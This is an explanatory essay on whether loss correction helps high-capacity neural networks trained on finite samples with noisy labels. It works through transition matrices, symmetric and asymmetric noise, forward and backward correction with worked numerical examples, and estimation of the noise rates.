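# Does loss correction still help high-capacity neural networks trained on finite, noisy samples?

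## Noisy labels, loss correction and the question at issue

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train a classifier. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs agree with a set of labelled examples, so the network also learns from any wrong labels. Loss correction is one family of remedies. It changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises, using known or estimated rates at which examples of one class are labelled as another. The data and the network stay the same.

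Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, adapted two such corrections to deep networks. They also remarked in passing that large networks should not need correction in principle, but that it would probably help in practice because training sets are finite. This remark combines several claims, and separating them requires some terminology.

### How training sets acquire wrong labels

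Having experts label millions of examples costs too much, so dataset builders use cheaper methods such as crowdsourcing, which pays strangers online to do the labelling. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how often such workers err. They collected three independent labels for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and offered workers three cents for every ten images. A single worker's label was wrong 17 to 18% of the time, and for about 40% of the images at least one of the three workers chose a wrong class. Taking a majority vote cut the error rate to 9%.

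Another substitute is the search engine, where the keyword that retrieves a picture becomes its label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that images in ImageNet-1k, the best-known benchmark in image recognition, typically got their labels this way. They re-annotated its validation set, which researchers use to test models rather than train them, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images also showed objects from more than one class. The theory of label noise assumes that every example has exactly one true class, which is a simplification for such images.

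Labels can also come from the text around an image. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, gathered more than a million clothing photographs from shopping websites and labelled each by the keywords in the seller's description. Some errors were arbitrary, because the text and picture did not match. Others were understandable, such as sellers describing hoodies as windbreakers. Wei and colleagues list the estimated share of wrong labels in this dataset, Clothing1M, as 38%. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, give a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for real datasets, which puts Clothing1M near the top. Their survey adds that labels can also be wrong because experts disagree on hard cases or because an attacker flips them on purpose.

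### Posteriors and the transition matrix

The clean label of an example is its true class. The noisy label is the class that the training set records, which may be wrong. The clean posterior gives the probability of each clean label for a given input, and it can assign probability to more than one class. For example, a blurred photograph might show a cat with probability 0.4 and a dog with probability 0.6. The noisy posterior gives the probability of each noisy label for the same input.

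The transition matrix T links the two. Its entry in row i, column j is the probability that the labelling process records true class i as class j. Suppose that annotators recognise cats well and dogs less well:

| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row sums to 1, because every example receives some label. Patrini and colleagues use true classes as rows, as does most later work. But *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts the noisy label first, which swaps rows and columns, so someone who copies a formula from one paper into another can use the wrong matrix without noticing.

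The noisy posterior is the sum of the rows of T, each weighted by the clean probability of its class (in matrix notation, the transpose of T times the clean posterior). For the blurred photograph, the probability of the recorded label "cat" is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the label is more likely to be "cat" even though the picture more probably shows a dog. For a clearer photograph, with a clean posterior of 0.1 for cat and 0.9 for dog, the label "dog" has probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.64, so "dog" is still the more probable label, but by a smaller margin.

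A problem is immune to label noise if the noise leaves the most probable class unchanged at every input. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise* that a learner who does as well as possible on the noisy labels then also does as well as possible on the clean ones, and can ignore the noise. Many papers make the weaker assumption that T is diagonally dominant, meaning that the largest entry in every row is the probability of the correct label. Diagonal dominance alone does not guarantee immunity. The cat-and-dog matrix is diagonally dominant, but it still changes the most probable class for the blurred photograph.

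Three models of noise recur in the literature. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, each of the nine wrong labels has a probability of about 2.2%. The stated rate is not always the share of labels that are wrong. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) corrupted labels by redrawing them at random from all ten classes, including the right one, so a corruption level of 50% makes only 45% of the labels wrong.

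In class-conditional noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class but not on the individual input, as in the table above. Patrini and colleagues use this model, which they and others also call asymmetric noise. It can represent annotators' tendency to confuse dogs with cats more often than with fish.

Under instance-dependent noise, the noise rates depend on the individual input as well as its class, so each input has its own matrix T(x). Real labelling errors follow this pattern. Xiao and colleagues fitted a noise model to their clothing data and applied it to four T-shirts. The estimated chance of a correct label was 91% and 82% for the two that were easy to recognise, but only 24% and 31% for the two that resembled another category. A single T for the whole dataset averages over such differences. Wei and colleagues also concluded, partly from statistical tests,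 that their human annotators' errors depended on the image and not only on its class.

### What training minimises

A loss function scores a prediction against a label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average score. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

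Averaged over many labels drawn for the same input, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the labels' actual frequencies. This is the wrong target when the labels are noisy. On the blurred photograph, a model that reports the noisy posterior (0.54 cat, 0.46 dog) has an average loss of 0.69 against the noisy labels, while one that reports the clean posterior (0.4 cat, 0.6 dog) has a loss of 0.73. Uncorrected training treats the noisy labels as true, so it favors the first model. Both corrections change which model has the lower average loss. Forward correction passes the model's predicted probabilities through T before comparing them with the noisy labels. Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T, so that the corrected loss, averaged over the noise, equals the clean loss.

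The benchmark for all of these methods is the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable class and has the lowest possible average error. On photographs like the blurred one, it predicts "dog" and is still wrong 40% of the time, because the image does not contain enough information to determine the class.

Claims about which predictions give the lowest loss usually concern the expected risk, which is the average loss over every example that the world and the labelling process could produce. Training has access only to the empirical risk, the average over the training set. The two agree with unlimited data but can differ greatly when the training set is finite. In classification, this is because an input such as the blurred photograph normally occurs only once, with one label. If that label is "cat", the sample contains no information at that input about the split between 0.54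 and 0.46, and a network that predicts "cat" with complete confidence brings its loss there to zero. The network can learn about the split only from other, similar photographs, and only if it treats them as similar.

### The remark and its two halves

In their review of earlier work, Patrini and colleagues note that even mild symmetric noise can leave low-capacity models, typically linear ones, little better than random guessing. The Bayes classifier, however, stays the same under symmetric noise and, according to a result they cite, under instance-dependent noise too. A model flexible enough to represent the Bayes classifier should therefore learn it from noisy labels, given enough of them. This is the reasoning behind the first half of their remark, that "in principle loss correction should not be necessary for high-capacity models".

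The second half is that correction may in practice make up for what these models lose by training on finite samples. More exactly, Patrini and colleagues expected that optimising the corrected objective directly would be "beneficial in the finite-sample case". They left the passage unchanged when the paper appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2017.

The first half, unlike the second, is an inference from theorems, and its weak point is that the theorems may not cover the noise at hand. The paper's own method is for class-conditional noise, and the cat-and-dog matrix is an example of such noise that changes the Bayes classifier. Class-conditional noise is a special case of instance-dependent noise, so the Bayes classifier cannot be immune to all instance-dependent noise either, and the result the paper cites must depend on further conditions.

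The second half is an expectation, which the paper does not prove. Its two theorems about the corrections concern population averages, and the authors say in their conclusion that these guarantee optimality "in the limit of infinite data". According to the first half, correction has nothing to add in that limit. The paper also reports experiments, all necessarily on finite samples, but an experiment can show that correction raised accuracy without showing that it did so because the sample was finite.

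### What "high capacity" and "help" can mean

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two senses of "high capacity". Older theory concerned which functions a network can represent over its whole domain. In that sense, a high-capacity network can represent the Bayes classifier or the posterior from which it is derived. Zhang and colleagues asked instead which labellings of a finite sample a network can reproduce. They proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, that comes to about 103,000 parameters, and one of the networks they trained had 1.6 million.

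A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than training examples, and Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, still describe modern networks as heavily overparameterised. They also observe that fitting random labels requires a wider network as the training set grows, so capacity in this sense is relative to the amount of data. Capacity also depends on the training procedure. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) defines effective capacity as the set of functions a model can reach under a given training recipe, so stopping training early can lower a network's capacity without changing its number of parameters.

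From here on, a high-capacity network is one flexible enough to fit every label in its training set, including random ones, and memorisation is the fitting of individual wrong labels. The first half of the remark requires high capacity only in the other sense, the ability to represent the right answer. That is enough with unlimited data, because the same kind of input appears with conflicting labels and no network can fit them all, so the best it can do is match their frequencies. In a finite sample, most of this conflict disappears, and a network that can memorise can fit each wrong label separately. The flexibility that makes correction look unnecessary with unlimited data therefore also contributes to memorisation in finite samples, which correction might be used to reduce.

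"Help" is just as vague, because Patrini and colleagues do not say what would improve. There are at least three candidates. The obvious one is accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model's top class matches the clean label.

Calibration is separate from accuracy and describes how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy alongside the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the earlier example of the clearer photograph, a network trained without correction on unlimited data answers "dog" with 64% confidence, though such pictures show dogs 90% of the time. "Dog" is still the best answer, but the confidence is 26 points too low. The claim that correction is unnecessary in principle can therefore be true for accuracy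 but false for calibration, and more data of the same kind will not correct the confidence.

The remaining candidate is a reduction in the amount of data needed. Two methods might both approach the Bayes classifier, but one might need only half as many examples. This kind of help vanishes when data are unlimited, so it fits the second half of the remark best. On a training set of fixed size, however, it appears as a gain in accuracy, as does removing an error that no amount of data would fix. To distinguish the two effects, an experimenter has to use noise that preserves immunity, or train on sets of several sizes and see whether the advantage shrinks as they grow.

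## Why a flexible model with unlimited data can often ignore label noise

Suppose a network can output any probabilities for any input. With unlimited data, it minimizes its loss on noisy labels by outputting the noisy posterior, so it predicts the most probable noisy label. It needs correction to be accurate only if that label differs from the most probable clean label. Under symmetric noise, the two labels are the same up to a high noise rate.

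### Symmetric noise keeps the classes in order

Let there be K classes, and let the labelling process replace the true label with probability ρ, choosing each of the K − 1 wrong labels equally often. An input can receive a given label in two ways: it belongs to that class and keeps its label, or it belongs to another class and its label changes to this one. If the class has clean probability p, its noisy probability q is

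q = (1 − ρ) × p + ρ/(K − 1) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) × p + ρ/(K − 1)

The factor in front of p and the constant at the end are the same for every class. The noisy posterior is therefore the clean one scaled down plus a constant, and the order of the classes stays the same as long as the factor is positive. The factor is positive for every ρ below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

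For example, with ten classes and a noise rate of 60%, the factor is 1/3 and the constant is about 0.067. A photograph with clean probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for deer then has noisy probabilities of 0.233 for cat, 0.167 for dog, 0.133 for deer and 0.067 for each of the other seven classes. "Cat" is still the most common label for such photographs, although fewer than a quarter of them carry it.

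At a noise rate of (K − 1)/K, the factor is zero and the labels contain no information. Above that rate the factor is negative, so the most probable class becomes the rarest label. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes. Average accuracy over five runs was 99.0% with clean labels, 98.0% with half the labels wrong and 84.9% at a noise rate of 85%. It fell to 9.1% at 90% noise and to 0.1% at 95%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, as expected with a negative factor. Accuracy falls just before the threshold because the sample is finite. At 85% noise, a digit's correct label has a probability of 0.15 and each wrong label 0.094, and detecting that gap takes many examples.

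### What goes wrong with a linear model

This derivation assumes a model that can set its probabilities at each input independently. A linear model cannot, because it scores every input with the same few weights. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed how severe the resulting errors can be for boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple ones and picks the weights that lower a loss. Their theorem covers smooth convex losses that fall towards zero as the score for the correct class rises. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, among them. For every such loss and every noise rate between 0 and 50%, Long and Servedio construct a data set that a weighted vote classifies perfectly when the labels are clean. With symmetric noise, the vote with the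 lowest loss gets half the examples wrong. Stopping training early does not prevent this failure.

The data set has four examples, all in the positive class. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number. The rule "positive if the first coordinate is positive" classifies all four correctly. A linear model multiplies each coordinate by its own weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero.

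With logistic loss and 10% noise, the ideal score at every point is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or 2.20. A linear model can come close to this at (1, 0) with a first weight of about 2.2. If γ is 0.01, however, that weight adds only about 0.02 to the scores of the three examples near the origin, so the second weight all but decides them. Raising the second weight lifts the score at (0.01, 0.05) five times as fast as it lowers the score at (0.01, −0.01). Even though there are two examples at the latter point, the exchange reduces the average loss. The lowest loss gives these scores:

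| Example | Best linear model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.32 | 2.20 |
| (0.01, −0.01), twice | −0.16 | 2.20 |
| (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 | 2.20 |

The linear model classifies the two examples in the middle row as negative. With clean labels, training could have raised the first weight until even a coordinate of 0.01 produced a clearly positive score. With noise, some copies of (1, 0) have the wrong label, and a weight that large would give them a very high score and therefore a very large loss. The unrestricted model avoids this conflict because it can give all four examples the same moderate score. Long and Servedio note that if any function is allowed, the learner can give all errors an equally small loss.

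Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the decisive weakness in this example is the linear model class, whereas most other follow-up work blamed the convex loss or the boosting procedure. They prove that boosting with convex losses learns the Bayes classifier on the same four points, at any noise rate below 50%, when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of linear ones. Their analysis assumes that training covers every possible input, so it applies to unlimited data and does not address generalisation.

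Limited capacity would do no harm here if a learner could directly minimise the number of mistakes. With two classes and symmetric noise, any classifier with clean error rate e disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e. The classifier with the fewest noisy mistakes in any family therefore also has the fewest clean mistakes. On the four points, the correct rule disagrees with 10% of the noisy labels and the learned one with 50%. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) describe this tolerance in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* and point out that the number of mistakes is generally too hard to minimise directly, which is why practitioners use convex losses. A flexible model doesn't need a loss with this tolerance, because the probabilities that minimise cross-entropy also rank the right class highest.

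Long and Servedio's result is a worst case, and linear models often stay accurate despite label noise. Zhu and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear model, on two overlapping clouds of points. It averaged 92.1% accuracy with clean labels and 89.2% with 40% of the labels wrong.

### Exactly when the most probable class survives

Zhu and colleagues prove two theorems about immunity, the condition that noise leaves the most probable class unchanged at every input. Both theorems allow the transition matrix to vary across inputs.

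The first applies when the input fully determines the clean label, so the clean posterior always gives one class a probability of 1. Immunity then holds exactly when T(x) is diagonally dominant at every input. This is because the noisy posterior for an input in class i is row i of T(x), so the correct label is the most common one exactly when it has the largest entry in that row. Under that condition, the noise can be arbitrarily asymmetric. With ten classes, almost 90% of labels can be wrong, provided that no single wrong label becomes as frequent as the right one.

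Under the second theorem, which drops the assumption about the data, only symmetric noise below the (K − 1)/K threshold is harmless for every possible clean posterior, although its rate may differ between inputs. The derivation above shows that these conditions are sufficient. To show that they are necessary, Zhu and colleagues consider posteriors with ties. If all K classes are equally probable, the noisy labels must be equally probable too, which forces every column of T(x) to sum to 1. If K − 1 classes tie and the remaining one has a probability of zero, the noise must preserve that tie, so the remaining class's errors must be spread evenly over the others. Applying this to each class in turn leaves only symmetric noise. When two classes are almost equally probable, any noise that favours one of them can change which is more probable.

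This means only that asymmetric noise changes the most probable class in some possible data set, not in every one. The cat-and-dog matrix introduced earlier mislabels 10% of cats and 30% of dogs, so "dog" is the more common label only for photographs that show a dog with a probability above two thirds. The noise therefore changes the most probable class from dog to cat when that probability is between one half and two thirds, and it has no such effect in a data set without photographs in that range.

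For two classes, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) had already proved, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, that a flexible model with unlimited data can ignore label noise even when the flip rate depends on the input. Patrini and colleagues cited this kind of result, which holds only if, at any given input, both classes have the same chance of a flip and that chance is below one half. If the flip rate at an input is f, the noisy probability of a class lies 1 − 2f times as far from one half as the clean probability, and on the same side, so the more likely class stays the same. Blurred photographs may therefore have a higher flip rate than sharp ones, as long as equally blurred dogs and cats have the same rate.

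Menon and colleagues also bound a classifier's excess error, which is the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. The excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f) times the excess error on noisy labels, with the flip rate f taken at its highest value over all inputs. If the maximum flip rate is 40%, the multiplier is 5. Any method that approaches the best possible error on noisy labels therefore also approaches the best possible error on clean labels. Like the rest of the argument, this requires an unrestricted class of functions.

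This protection applies only to decisions made at a probability of one half. Suppose a clinic wants to refer every patient with more than a 10% chance of a disease. If the records are wrong 20% of the time, a patient with a 10% chance of the disease has a 26% chance of being recorded as having it. If the records are wrong 30% of the time, that noisy probability is 34%. The right cutoff for the noisy probability depends on the flip rate at each input, so a learner who ignores the noise cannot find it. Measures such as the F-score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, have the same problem because their best cutoff is usually not one half.

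### Where unlimited data does not help

Consider two classes, 0 and 1, and a labelling process that records 40% of class 1 as class 0 and 5% of class 0 as class 1. Most labels in each class are correct, so T is diagonally dominant. An input that belongs to class 1 with probability p receives the label 1 with probability

0.6 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.55 × p

This exceeds one half only when p is above 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Uncorrected training thus moves the decision threshold on the clean posterior from 0.5 to 0.82:

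| Clean probability of class 1 | Probability of label 1 | Uncorrected prediction | Uncorrected error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.215 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.380 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.490 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.545 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

More data only brings the learned threshold closer to 0.82. In general, if a is the flip rate from class 1 to class 0 and b is the flip rate from class 0 to class 1, the threshold is (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b). It equals one half when a = b, the case Menon and colleagues cover.

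The noisy posterior still ranks inputs in the right order here, because it rises steadily with p. Someone who knew the flip rates could therefore train the network as usual and predict class 1 whenever its output exceeds 0.325, the noisy probability at p = 0.5. But the noisy labels alone don't determine this cutoff. A noisy probability of 0.49 means an 80% chance of class 1 under these flip rates, but a 49% chance if the labels are clean. Any correction therefore needs information about the noise, or assumptions from which to infer it.

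The damage is greater when more than half of a class is labeled as one other class, so that T is no longer diagonally dominant. If sellers describe 60% of hoodies as windbreakers and 5% of windbreakers as hoodies, even an unmistakable hoodie is labeled "hoodie" only 40% of the time, so an uncorrected network with unlimited data never predicts "hoodie" for it. The overall noise rate can still be low. If hoodies make up 5% of the photographs, mislabeled hoodies account for only 3% of the data set. Correction with the right T could recover the class completely, because the label "hoodie" appears on 40% of clear hoodies and only 5% of clear windbreakers.

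### What correction gains in accuracy and in calibration

Feng and colleagues compare the two kinds of training assuming unlimited data, a true and diagonally dominant T(x), and a network that reaches the lowest expected loss. Forward correction then yields the clean posterior, and uncorrected training yields the noisy one. The result for forward correction also requires T(x) to be invertible, which diagonal dominance does not guarantee when there are three or more classes. For example, T(x) could have the rows (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The third row is the average of the first two, so no amount of noisy data can distinguish class 3 from an even mixture of classes 1 and 2.

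Where the clean posterior is recoverable, the theorem gives the exact accuracy gain from correction. The gain is zero at inputs where noise leaves the most probable class unchanged. Elsewhere, it is the clean probability of the best class minus the clean probability of the class that noise makes most probable. The total gain is the average over all inputs. In the 40%-and-5% example, the gain is close to zero near p = 0.5, where both classes are about equally likely, and rises to 0.64 just below the shifted threshold. If clean probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Bayes classifier would be right 75% of the time and the uncorrected network 65%. If every clean probability were 0 or 1, both would always be right. The accuracy gain therefore depends as much on how many ambiguous inputs the data contain as on the noise.

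Correction improves calibration even at inputs, such as the clearer photograph of the dog, where it leaves accuracy unchanged. If every image in a ten-class dataset is unambiguous and symmetric noise makes 40% of the labels wrong, correction does not improve accuracy but removes a calibration error of 40 percentage points.

By the theorem, the calibration error is zero with correction and above zero without it, though the second result can have exceptions. Under symmetric noise, the uncorrected network is underconfident at every input where one class is clearly the most likely, so its errors are all in the same direction. Under asymmetric noise, it can be overconfident at some inputs and underconfident at others. If such inputs share a confidence level, their errors can cancel in the average, but an exact cancellation would be a coincidence.

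### When correction is unnecessary in principle

The claim by Patrini and colleagues can therefore hold only for choosing the most probable class, not for estimating calibrated probabilities or making decisions in which some errors are worse than others. It also requires a network that can represent the noisy posterior and training that reaches the lowest expected loss.

For the model to ignore the noise, the noise must also meet one of three conditions. It can be symmetric at each input with a rate below (K − 1)/K, whatever the data. It can be diagonally dominant at every input, if the inputs determine their clean labels. Or it can be another kind of noise that leaves the most probable class unchanged for the inputs in the data, which in the two-class example means that no inputs fall between the old threshold and the new one.

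Real labelling errors are not symmetric, so whether they can be ignored usually depends on how nearly they meet the last condition. Zhu and colleagues estimated this for the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, using the worst version, in which 40% of labels are wrong. They trained two linear classifiers on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, one with the clean labels and one with the noisy labels. Comparing the classifiers suggested that the noise changes the most probable class for at most about 4% of images. The estimate is rough because it treats the outputs of two fitted models as the true posteriors. If it is right, even perfect correction with unlimited data could raise accuracy on these labels by at most about four percentage points.

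## How loss correction works and where the noise rates come from

Backward correction uses the transition matrix T to undo the noise in the loss, whereas forward correction uses it to add the noise to the network's prediction. With unlimited data and the right T, both lead a flexible network to the clean posterior, but they treat individual labels very differently. In an example with two classes, 0 and 1, symmetric noise flips 20% of the labels, and the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 for one input.

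### Backward correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived backward correction for two classes by requiring that the corrected loss, averaged over the noise, equal the ordinary loss on the true label. As before, a is the flip rate from class 1 to class 0, and b is the flip rate from class 0 to class 1. Let ℓ1 and ℓ0 be the ordinary losses for labels 1 and 0, and c1 and c0 the corrected losses. An example of class 1 keeps its label with probability 1 − a and gets label 0 with probability a, which gives the first equation. The second equation is the same condition for class 0.

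(1 − a) × c1 + a × c0 = ℓ1

b × c1 + (1 − b) × c0 = ℓ0

The solution is

c1 = ((1 − b) × ℓ1 − a × ℓ0) / (1 − a − b)

c0 = ((1 − a) × ℓ0 − b × ℓ1) / (1 − a − b)

For a prediction of 0.9, cross-entropy is 0.1054 if the label is 1 and 2.3026 if it is 0. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.1054 − 0.2 × 2.3026)/0.6 = −0.627 for label 1 and 3.035 for label 0. If the true class is 1, the first value occurs 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.105, which equals the cross-entropy on the clean label.

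In matrix form, the two equations set T times the vector of corrected losses equal to the vector of ordinary losses. Patrini and colleagues' first theorem extends the method to any number of classes by multiplying the ordinary losses by the inverse of T. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that this amounts to training on a changed label. In the example, the recorded label 1 becomes a target of 4/3 for class 1 and −1/3 for class 0. The negative entry lowers the loss as the network makes class 0 less probable.

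Because the equality holds for every prediction, any model, flexible or not, has the same average corrected loss on unlimited noisy data as its average ordinary loss on clean data. On Long and Servedio's four points, where noise makes a linear model misclassify some of them, training with backward correction on unlimited noisy data would be equivalent to training on clean labels, so the linear model would classify all four correctly.

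The drawback is that the correction divides by 1 − a − b, which shrinks as the noise grows. At a flip rate of 40% the divisor is 0.2, and the same prediction of 0.9 has corrected losses of −4.29 and 6.70, which still average 0.105 over the random flips. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss can be up to 2/(1 − a − b) times as steep as the original, or 3.3 times at 20% noise and 10 times at 40%.

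### Forward correction

Forward correction keeps the ordinary loss function but changes the probabilities that enter it. The network's output is its estimate of the clean posterior, here 0.9 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 0. Passing this estimate through T gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 that the recorded label is 1. The loss is −ln 0.74 = 0.301 if the recorded label is 1, and −ln 0.26 = 1.347 if it is 0.

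Average cross-entropy over noisy labels is lowest when the probabilities used in the loss equal the noisy posterior. Forward correction multiplies the network's output by the transpose of T before computing the loss, and the noisy posterior is the clean posterior multiplied by the same matrix. If T is invertible, the average loss is therefore lowest only when the network outputs the clean posterior. Patrini and colleagues prove this in their second theorem for a family of losses that are minimized at the true probabilities, including cross-entropy and squared error.

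With cross-entropy, forward correction is maximum likelihood estimation for the noisy labels. Suppose we draw an example's true class from the network's probabilities and then draw its label from that class's row of T. Forward correction computes the probability that this process produces the recorded label. The total forward loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the training set, so minimising it selects the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable.

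This guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction because it covers only the best possible prediction. If the true class is certainly 1, a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on the clean label but an average forward loss of 0.510. Even a perfect prediction of 1 has an average forward loss of 0.500. The forward loss therefore does not measure how well an imperfect model performs on clean labels. The theorem also requires a network that can output the clean posterior at every input, which is a mild condition for a high-capacity network but one that a linear model usually fails.

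### What the corrected losses reward

Suppose the recorded label is 1 and the network becomes more and more certain of class 1:

| Probability of class 1 | Uncorrected loss | Forward loss | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.301 | −0.627 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.231 | −1.522 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.224 | −2.301 |

The backward loss falls without limit because the term for class 0 has a negative weight and grows without bound. The forward loss cannot fall below −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 because the recorded label gets a probability of at most 0.8, even when the model is certain of its prediction.

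This floor is too low to prevent memorisation. A network that predicts every recorded label with certainty, including the wrong ones, has an average loss of 0.223, while one that predicts every true class with certainty has an average loss of 0.500. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (Toner and Storkey) makes the same comparison for 40% noise, where the floor is 0.511 and predicting the true classes gives a loss of 0.673.

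### How strongly each label moves the network

A classification network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score determines how strongly an example pushes that score up or down. Let p_i be the predicted probability of class i, and let k be the recorded label. Forward correction computes the probability of k as S, the sum of p_j × T_jk over all classes j.

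Raising the score of class i slightly increases p_i at a rate of p_i × (1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at a rate of p_i × p_j. S therefore changes at a rate of p_i × (T_ik − S). The loss is −ln S, so its gradient is this rate divided by −S:

gradient for class i = p_i − p_i × T_ik / S

By Bayes' rule, the last term is the probability that the true class is i, given the recorded label k and the network's current prediction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this probability the reverse posterior in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*. Uncorrected training instead subtracts 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class, as if the label were certain to be correct.

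If the recorded label is 0 in the example, the reverse posterior of class 1 is 0.9 × 0.2/0.26 = 0.69. The label therefore pushes the score of class 1 down with a force of 0.9 − 0.69 = 0.21. Without correction, the force would be 0.9. The table compares all three methods at the same prediction:

| Recorded label | Uncorrected | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up 0.10 | up 0.07 | up 0.43 |
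| 0 | down 0.90 | down 0.21 | down 1.23 |
| Average if the true class is 1 | down 0.10 | up 0.02 | up 0.10 |

Uncorrected training pulls the prediction from 0.9 towards 0.8, the share of such inputs that are labelled 1. Both corrections push it towards 1, and the average gradient under backward correction is the same as with clean labels.

Forward correction treats a label as probably wrong when the network gives it a low enough probability. Zhang and colleagues give the condition: class j becomes more plausible than the recorded class k once p_j/p_k exceeds T_kk/T_jk. With two classes and 20% noise, that threshold is 4, which the network reaches when it gives class j a probability of 0.8. Because the correction depends on the network's own predictions, an early mistake can persist, since correct labels that contradict it have less effect. For example, if the network gives class 1 a probability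 of only 0.1 and the example is correctly labeled 1, the gradient raising the class 1 score is 0.21, compared with 0.9 without correction.

### Why forward correction usually trains better

Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction often performs better than backward correction. They suspected that inverting T causes numerical problems, or that backward correction changes the shape of the loss and makes it harder to minimise. They did not suspect a statistical cause, since both methods are optimal in the limit of infinite data. Backward correction combines the losses for all labels with coefficients that can differ by orders of magnitude, while forward correction always produces probabilities between 0 and 1. If T is close to having no inverse, they suggested mixing it with the identity matrix, which represents noise-free labels. This makes the correction milder but no longer exact.

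They particularly suspect the curvature of the loss, but this fits poorly with another theorem in the same paper, which states that backward correction leaves the curvature unchanged in networks built from ReLUs. Their own networks used these simple piecewise linear units.

The size of the pushes is a more convincing explanation. With two classes and symmetric noise, both corrections push the score of class 1 in proportion to the recorded label minus the predicted probability that the recorded label is 1. In the example, this difference is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 for the label 1 and 0 − 0.74 = −0.74 for the label 0. Backward correction multiplies the difference by 1/0.6 = 1.67 at every prediction. Forward correction multiplies it by 0.60 at a prediction of 0.5, 0.28 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99.

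Backward correction therefore still produces large gradients when the prediction is almost perfect. Their direction depends on the observed label, so they cancel only when averaged over many similar inputs. In a finite training set, an input usually has one label, so nothing cancels the gradient at that input. Under forward correction, the gradients shrink as the network becomes confident.

### Counting errors in a clean subset

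Both corrections require T. The most direct way to estimate it is to have experts relabel a random part of the training set and count how often each true class carries each recorded label. Patrini and colleagues did this for Clothing1M, which includes 50,000 additional training images that have clean labels. They compared these labels with the noisy ones for the same images.

Counting requires no assumption about the network, and its accuracy is easy to calculate. With 200 checked examples of a class, an entry of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.03. Each class needs its own sample, so the number of examples to check grows with the number of classes. The checked examples must also be typical of the rest. If experts check only clear photographs, the count will understate the noise.

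If only the decision between two classes matters, the full matrix is not needed. Natarajan and colleagues show that it is enough to weight the ordinary loss by 1 − α for examples labeled 1 and by α for those labeled 0, where α = (1 − a + b)/2. In the earlier case, where 40% of class 1 and 5% of class 0 have the wrong label, α is 0.325, which is also the corrected cutoff for the noisy posterior. Under symmetric noise, α is 1/2 and the weights are equal, which agrees with the finding that such noise needs no correction for accuracy.

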